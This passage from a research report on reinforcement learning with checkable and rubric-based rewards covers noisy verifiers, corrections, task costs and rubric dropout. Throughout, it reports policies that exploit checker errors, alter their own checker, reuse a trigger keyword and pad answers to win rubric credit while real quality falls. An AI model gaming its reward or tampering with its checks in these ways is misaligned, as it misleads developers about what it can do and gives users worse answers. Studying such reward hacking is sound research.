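A developer who knows the two error rates can make a simple correction for random errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each reward $r$ with $(r - \mathrm{FPR})/J$. In the earlier example, an accepted answer then gets 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, and a rejected one gets −0.29. The average reward becomes exactly 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. GRPO would cancel the correction when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the correction has to come after that step. The correction also makes the rewards much noisier when $J$ is small. At a $J$ of 0.1, the rewards for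 accepted and rejected answers differ by 10.

Their second method needs only the share of correct answers the checker rejects, which they estimate during training by having a small language model re-examine some of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the method raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the errors depended on format, but the gains with real checkers were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. It didn't help when the reference answers were wrong in the same way as the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi found no tests of either method against errors that a policy can learn to trigger.

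A developer can't spot those errors by watching the reward. Suppose the checker at first accepts 50% of answers, and 10% of those are wrong. Later it accepts 60%, and 30% of those are wrong. The reward has risen by ten points, but the share of answers that are correct has fallen from 45% to 42%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a developer can't use the training record alone to distinguish this run from one in which every accepted answer is correct, because the same answers and rewards would appear in both.

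The proof assumes no other information about correctness, so it does not apply when someone reads a sample of accepted answers to see whether they are correct. Moya and colleagues use such audits to correct the training update. In one of their experiments, a language model's reward was rising while its correctness fell, and the correction reversed the fall.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training 4-billion-parameter policies against seven deliberately degraded checkers on a task that also has an exact checker. The exact checker scores every answer, which shows how far the reward has drifted from the truth at each step. The paper also reports that rewards based only on the outcome reached their maximum within a few steps and then gave the policy little more to learn from.

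Using an exact checker occasionally may not be enough. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using one every ten steps meant that training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing a collapse required an exact check every second step. Even then, the policy kept using the keyword.

### Different in kind, or in size and structure?

Most checkers differ from preference rewards in the size and structure of their errors. Random error slows learning under both kinds of reward, but the lasting damage comes from errors the policy can learn to exploit. Gao and colleagues drew much the same distinction for reward models.

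As with reward models, using a larger checker or retraining the existing one helps but doesn't remove every error. In a study that Gupta and Joshi include, training with a 4-billion-parameter checker levelled off at a best score of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter checker. In another, retraining a judge on answers it had wrongly accepted prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives, but a fresh search then found new weaknesses, with false positive rates of about 9% to 31%.

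Pass-or-fail checks do have one structural advantage over reward models. If the checker accepts every correct answer, a wrong answer can earn as much reward as a correct one but never more, so a policy that answers correctly gains no reward by switching to wrong answers. Reward-model scores have no maximum, and a policy can often raise its score by making even the best possible answer worse.

This protects policies that can already solve the problem. When a policy almost never solves a problem, a wrong answer that passes the checker may be much easier to find than a correct one, and GRPO reinforces whichever the policy finds. Gupta and Joshi report that policies able to alter their own checker return to exploiting it most readily when honest rewards are scarce. The risk is therefore greatest on the hard problems where developers most want extra compute to help.

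Checkers are also easier to repair than reward models. Zhang estimates that fixing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of the false positives, and the new tests would stay valid however much the policy changed. Reward models need new comparisons as the policy moves away from their training data.

Training on checkable rewards differs in kind from training on preferences only where the checker tests exactly the property wanted, as a sound proof checker does for a correctly stated theorem. Most software tests do not meet that condition, and there is little direct evidence about training on long software tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model and most used mathematical tasks. None of the 46 examined how checker errors affect the training of agents on long tasks.

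## How many tasks can be checked cheaply enough

Khatri and colleagues' 8B model levelled off near 65% on one fixed set of maths problems. Adding problems can raise such a ceiling, and in *CUA-Gym* the run with the most tasks reached the highest performance. How far developers can raise the ceiling this way depends on how many suitable tasks they can get, what each one costs, and whether training on them also improves performance on other tasks.

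### The bet on thousands of environments

An environment is the setting in which a model attempts a task, including the files, programs or websites it can act on. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes AI developers' bet that models will learn general skills if they are trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments. One such skill is making progress for weeks on an open-ended job despite errors and ambiguity. Supporters accept that models need vastly more practice than people do, but they care more about how quickly the finished model learns within a session, because a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses.

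A direct test would hold the total number of attempts fixed, vary the number of environments, and measure performance in environments left out of training. *CUA-Gym* is a partial test, because it varies the number of tasks but all of them involve operating a computer. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses five environments, including a shopping site, a simulated household and a crafting game, with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Five environments are too few to show how transfer changes as the number grows into the thousands.

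*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), a position paper, argues that adding tasks to the same environment isn't enough to teach agents to adapt, because the environment's rules stay the same. It argues that training must also change the rules, the interface and the feedback. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says most work also keeps the harness fixed, meaning the software that connects the model to its environment, and proposes varying it too.

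The evidence on transfer is mixed. Reflection says Beam's browsing improved during a phase with no browsing tasks, while Cheng and colleagues' maths training raised one model's planning score and lowered another's. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports better generalisation from training on general tasks inside a computer sandbox. That would help with the supply of tasks, since general ones are much easier to collect than software engineering ones. Chetan Rane of Scale AI told Kantrowitz (*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, 2026) that some generalisation happens but "there are fundamental limitations". Scale sells training environments and would sell more if transfer were weak, so his opinion is only modest evidence.

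### Patel's objection

Patel argues that, besides a reliable check, a developer needs to be able to run many attempts in parallel from the same starting state, a property he calls "grindability". This is easy for coding, where the developer can copy a repository with a missing feature into a thousand containers and set an agent to work in each. But a thousand agents can't practise on Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect and block them.

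GRPO compares attempts at the same task with each other, so they all need to start from the same state. If some started from an easier position, GRPO would reinforce whatever those attempts happened to do. The policy would learn nothing from a single attempt, because there would be no others to compare it with. PPO can use single attempts, but its value model has to learn from many.

The result of starting a company, fighting a court case or running for election is clear enough, but it takes months or years to arrive. Nobody can rerun the same election a thousand times with one decision changed. Patel thinks models will have to learn such skills from small amounts of real experience, which current training does very inefficiently.

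Computer use has lagged behind coding and maths, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. He suggests that one underrated reason is that computer tasks are harder to repeat. He also mentions that models get less good visual data in pretraining and that video quickly fills their context.

There is good evidence that live websites are a problem. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, uses its own versions of 31 websites, partly to avoid anti-bot blocks, changing layouts and histories that nobody could reproduce. Barber and Denain note in an Epoch AI newsletter that Amazon has blocked most AI agents and sued the AI search company Perplexity over its shopping tool.

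The lag itself has shrunk since Patel wrote. On the original OSWorld, whose tasks take a person about two minutes, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 already scored 83.4% in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash*. By August the best system on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) had reached 90.2%. The median task in *OSWorld 2.0* takes a person about 1.6 hours, and scores there were much lower but rose quickly:

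| *OSWorld 2.0* | Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | Claude Opus 5, later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully completed | 20.6% | 44.3% |
| Score with partial credit | 54.8% | 77.7% |

The later figures come from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. According to Steel, a tracker of reported scores, the benchmark had a new release in August. Some of the rise could therefore come from changed tasks.

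This progress is consistent with Patel's view, because he expected computer use to improve quickly once AI could build faithful copies of websites. *OSWorld 2.0* also runs on copies that its designers can reset, so a high score there shows only that models can do tasks that can be replayed. Rapid progress on tasks that nobody can replay would be much stronger evidence against his view.

*OSWorld 2.0* reports that the agents could operate the interface but forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived midway, guessed instead of asking the user, and spent under 7% of their effort finding and repairing errors. Long coding projects also require the skills these agents lacked, so the lag may be partly due to the length of the work rather than the lack of a replayable website.

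Patel's last argument is weaker. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him that models trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that training on short tasks doesn't prepare models for long tasks, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. But Tillman's "compute extrapolation" suggests that some recent models keep improving beyond the lengths they trained on.

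### What a training task costs

Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at environment startups and AI developers. Several put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, with rare software tasks at $20,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that a simple copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's sources put a high-quality replica of a product like Slack at around $300,000. If each hosts 200 tasks, the simple copy adds $100 to the cost of each task and the high-quality replica adds $1,500.

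Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At $200 to $2,000 each, that would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks, so a large developer can afford the millions of tasks that the bet requires. Training on them costs more. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of $2,400 in compute per task from Mechanize, a company that makes such tasks, or $1.2 billion to $12 billion for all of them. Such estimates are very rough. In a 2025 discussion on Redwood Research's blog, one person suggested $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, and another thought that was too low by a factor of ten or a hundred.

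High-quality environments are harder to obtain. Barber and Denain's sources most often named resistance to reward hacking as the main requirement, and a startup founder said that achieving it takes many rounds of checking. A researcher at one lab complained that there are many useless environments because people have AI write buggy copies of websites.

Tasks also become less useful for training as the model improves. Several sources recommended tasks on which the policy succeeds at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested discarding a task once the policy succeeds about 70% of the time. A developer therefore needs a continuing supply of harder tasks, and a large stock of easy ones soon loses its value.

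Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that developers will come to prefer fewer, better tasks. The company has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its argument is sound if its compute estimate is roughly right. Saving $1,000 on a task makes little sense if a faulty check then wastes $2,400 of compute.

The construction of *OSWorld 2.0* independently supports this. When the team asked a language model to propose tasks, the results had unrealistic files, shallow workflows and openings for reward hacking, so about 90% of the final tasks came from trained annotators. For each task, a coding agent wrote tests for the scoring, two people completed the task, and several leading models then attempted it to expose remaining gaps. For example, a check on a walking route might test only the points along the way and so accept a driving route. Training sets may not need such careful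 auditing, but a policy in training makes far more attempts than a benchmark allows, so it has more chances to find a gap.

### Comparing with a known answer

Much useful work can't be checked by a program. The smallest step beyond ordinary checking is to keep a known answer but use a language model to judge whether the policy's answer means the same thing. Aggarwal and colleagues created 248,000 graduate-level maths and physics problems whose answers, such as equations and matrices, are hard to check with rules. Training on them improved four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters by 7.2% to 18.4% on a related benchmark.

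The team also collected 168 cases in which the rule-based Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether an answer matched. Human labels supported o3 in 94% of them, so the rules were usually at fault when the two disagreed. The 94% isn't o3's overall accuracy, because the sample leaves out every case in which both were wrong.

Formats that are easy to check can also make models look better than they are. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from multiple-choice questions, o3's score fell from 69.1% to 62.9% and Qwen3-235B's from 69.3% to 55.6%. Losing the chance to guess explains some of the drop, but Qwen had also been working backwards from the options. Aggarwal and colleagues got their best training results when they left out multiple-choice questions.

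### Rubrics and the judges that apply them

Medical advice has no single correct answer to compare with. For tasks like this, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics as the reward. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight, and a language model judges whether the answer meets each one. If $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 when the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise, the usual reward is

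$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about current medication and 2 for clear language. An answer that does everything except ask about medication gets 7/10, or 0.7.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science rubrics, using either a weak judge or a strong one. A panel of three leading models, which played no part in training, marked the same answers. At each checkpoint, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted and counted how many the whole panel rejected:

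| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 83% medical, 76% science | 92% in both |
| New credits the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| New credits the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| Score on the outside benchmark HealthBench | Peaked at step 200 | Still rising at the last checkpoint |

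By step 450, the policy trained with the weak judge had lost a quarter of its gain on HealthBench. The 14B and 32B policies showed almost the same rise in rejected credits as the 7B policy, which is some evidence against the idea that a fixed judge becomes less reliable as policies get larger.

In about a third of the cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion required several things and the answer had only some of them. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

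The other problem was the rubrics, and a better judge didn't solve it. Even after training with the strong judge, models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models that graded without it preferred the policy from before training. Answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the gains were on criteria that check whether something is present. If a rubric rewards an answer for mentioning the right treatment and doesn't penalize it for also mentioning two wrong ones, listing more treatments is a safer way to score. Mahmoud and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis, supported only by correlations.

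### Rising scores, falling quality, and rubric dropout

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed the decline more closely in *Rubric Dropout*, a study Scale Labs presented on its blog that September. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, they had both that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to questions outside the training set. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much per token, which makes it too expensive to grade every answer during training.

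With the 8B model on medical questions, the training judge's score and the stronger judge's score rose together until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score had dropped 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Late in training, the model filled its answers with repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

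GRPO may make this worse. Late in training, the policy earned about 98% of the available reward on the medical training rubrics. Suppose 15 of 16 answers meet every criterion and the last misses one worth 2% of the total. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so the last answer gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as if it had scored zero. Small differences in score therefore get as much weight as large ones, and late in training more of those small differences are likely to be the judge's mistakes.

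The remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. On average this only shrinks each answer's lead over its group, and GRPO's scaling cancels that. But it makes some leads noisier than others. Suppose one answer leads by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of staying, both leads average 2 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 1. A trick that satisfies one criterion gets a less consistent reward than an answer that is better all round. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as intuition, not an established mechanism.

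These are the stronger judge's scores for the 8B model:

| | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, best score | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Medical, average over steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Science, best score | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Science, average over steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it, and it barely changes the peak. Stopping the ordinary science run at its best checkpoint would have given 67.5, ten points above the later average with 50% dropout. The method is therefore most useful to a developer who can't measure quality often enough to know when to stop. Each setting had only one run, and a dropout rate of 60% did slightly worse than no dropout on the medical questions.

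Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the method. If three criteria test for the same thing, dropping each independently half the time removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a block raises that to 50%, and this improved results further in both subjects and at every model size.

The stronger judge is also limited because it grades by rubric too. If the rubrics on the outside benchmarks have the same gaps that Mahmoud and colleagues found, true quality could have started falling before step 240.

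Other groups try to improve the rubric itself. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the trouble to rewards that don't distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones, which suggests writing criteria that do. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts, and notes that dropout leaves their faults in place. If either approach works, it should raise the peak, which dropout hardly does.

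### Which ceiling each reward inherits

Creative writing is the hardest of these tasks to check. Jia and colleagues trained a judge to read two texts, write a critique and score each text from 0 to 10. During RL, they picked one of the policy's own texts at random as a reference. Each of its other texts got +1 if the judge scored it higher than the reference and −1 if not. This method needs no pre-written answer, but it compares the policy only with itself, so you can't tell from the average reward whether the writing is improving.

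Consistent verdicts were hard to get even before RL. The team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write example critiques, and it picked the first text about 60% of the time. Of 1,000 pairs, they kept only the 500 in which it chose the text people had preferred, regardless of which text came first. Because the judge learned from people's preferences, policies trained with it should have the same ceiling as preference training. Better judges and more comparisons can raise that ceiling.

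Training that compares answers with a reference should have a ceiling closer to that of verification, because the correct answer is fixed in advance and the judge decides only whether two answers match. If the judge rarely errs, progress is limited by the policy's ability to find correct answers and by the supply of problems. If the policy can learn to trigger false matches, progress can stop much earlier. Shen and colleagues' runs with this kind of reward did stop improving.

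Rubrics combine both kinds of limit. Many criteria are close to factual checks, such as whether an answer mentions a drug interaction, and a stronger judge makes those checks more reliable. But the set of criteria is still someone's estimate of what makes an answer good, and it leaves things out. The quality of a policy's answers can therefore peak and then decline during training on rubrics, even when the judge applies every criterion correctly. Rubrics would let developers train on far more kinds of work, but for each kind they would still need an independent measure of quality to tell when more RL compute has started to do harm.
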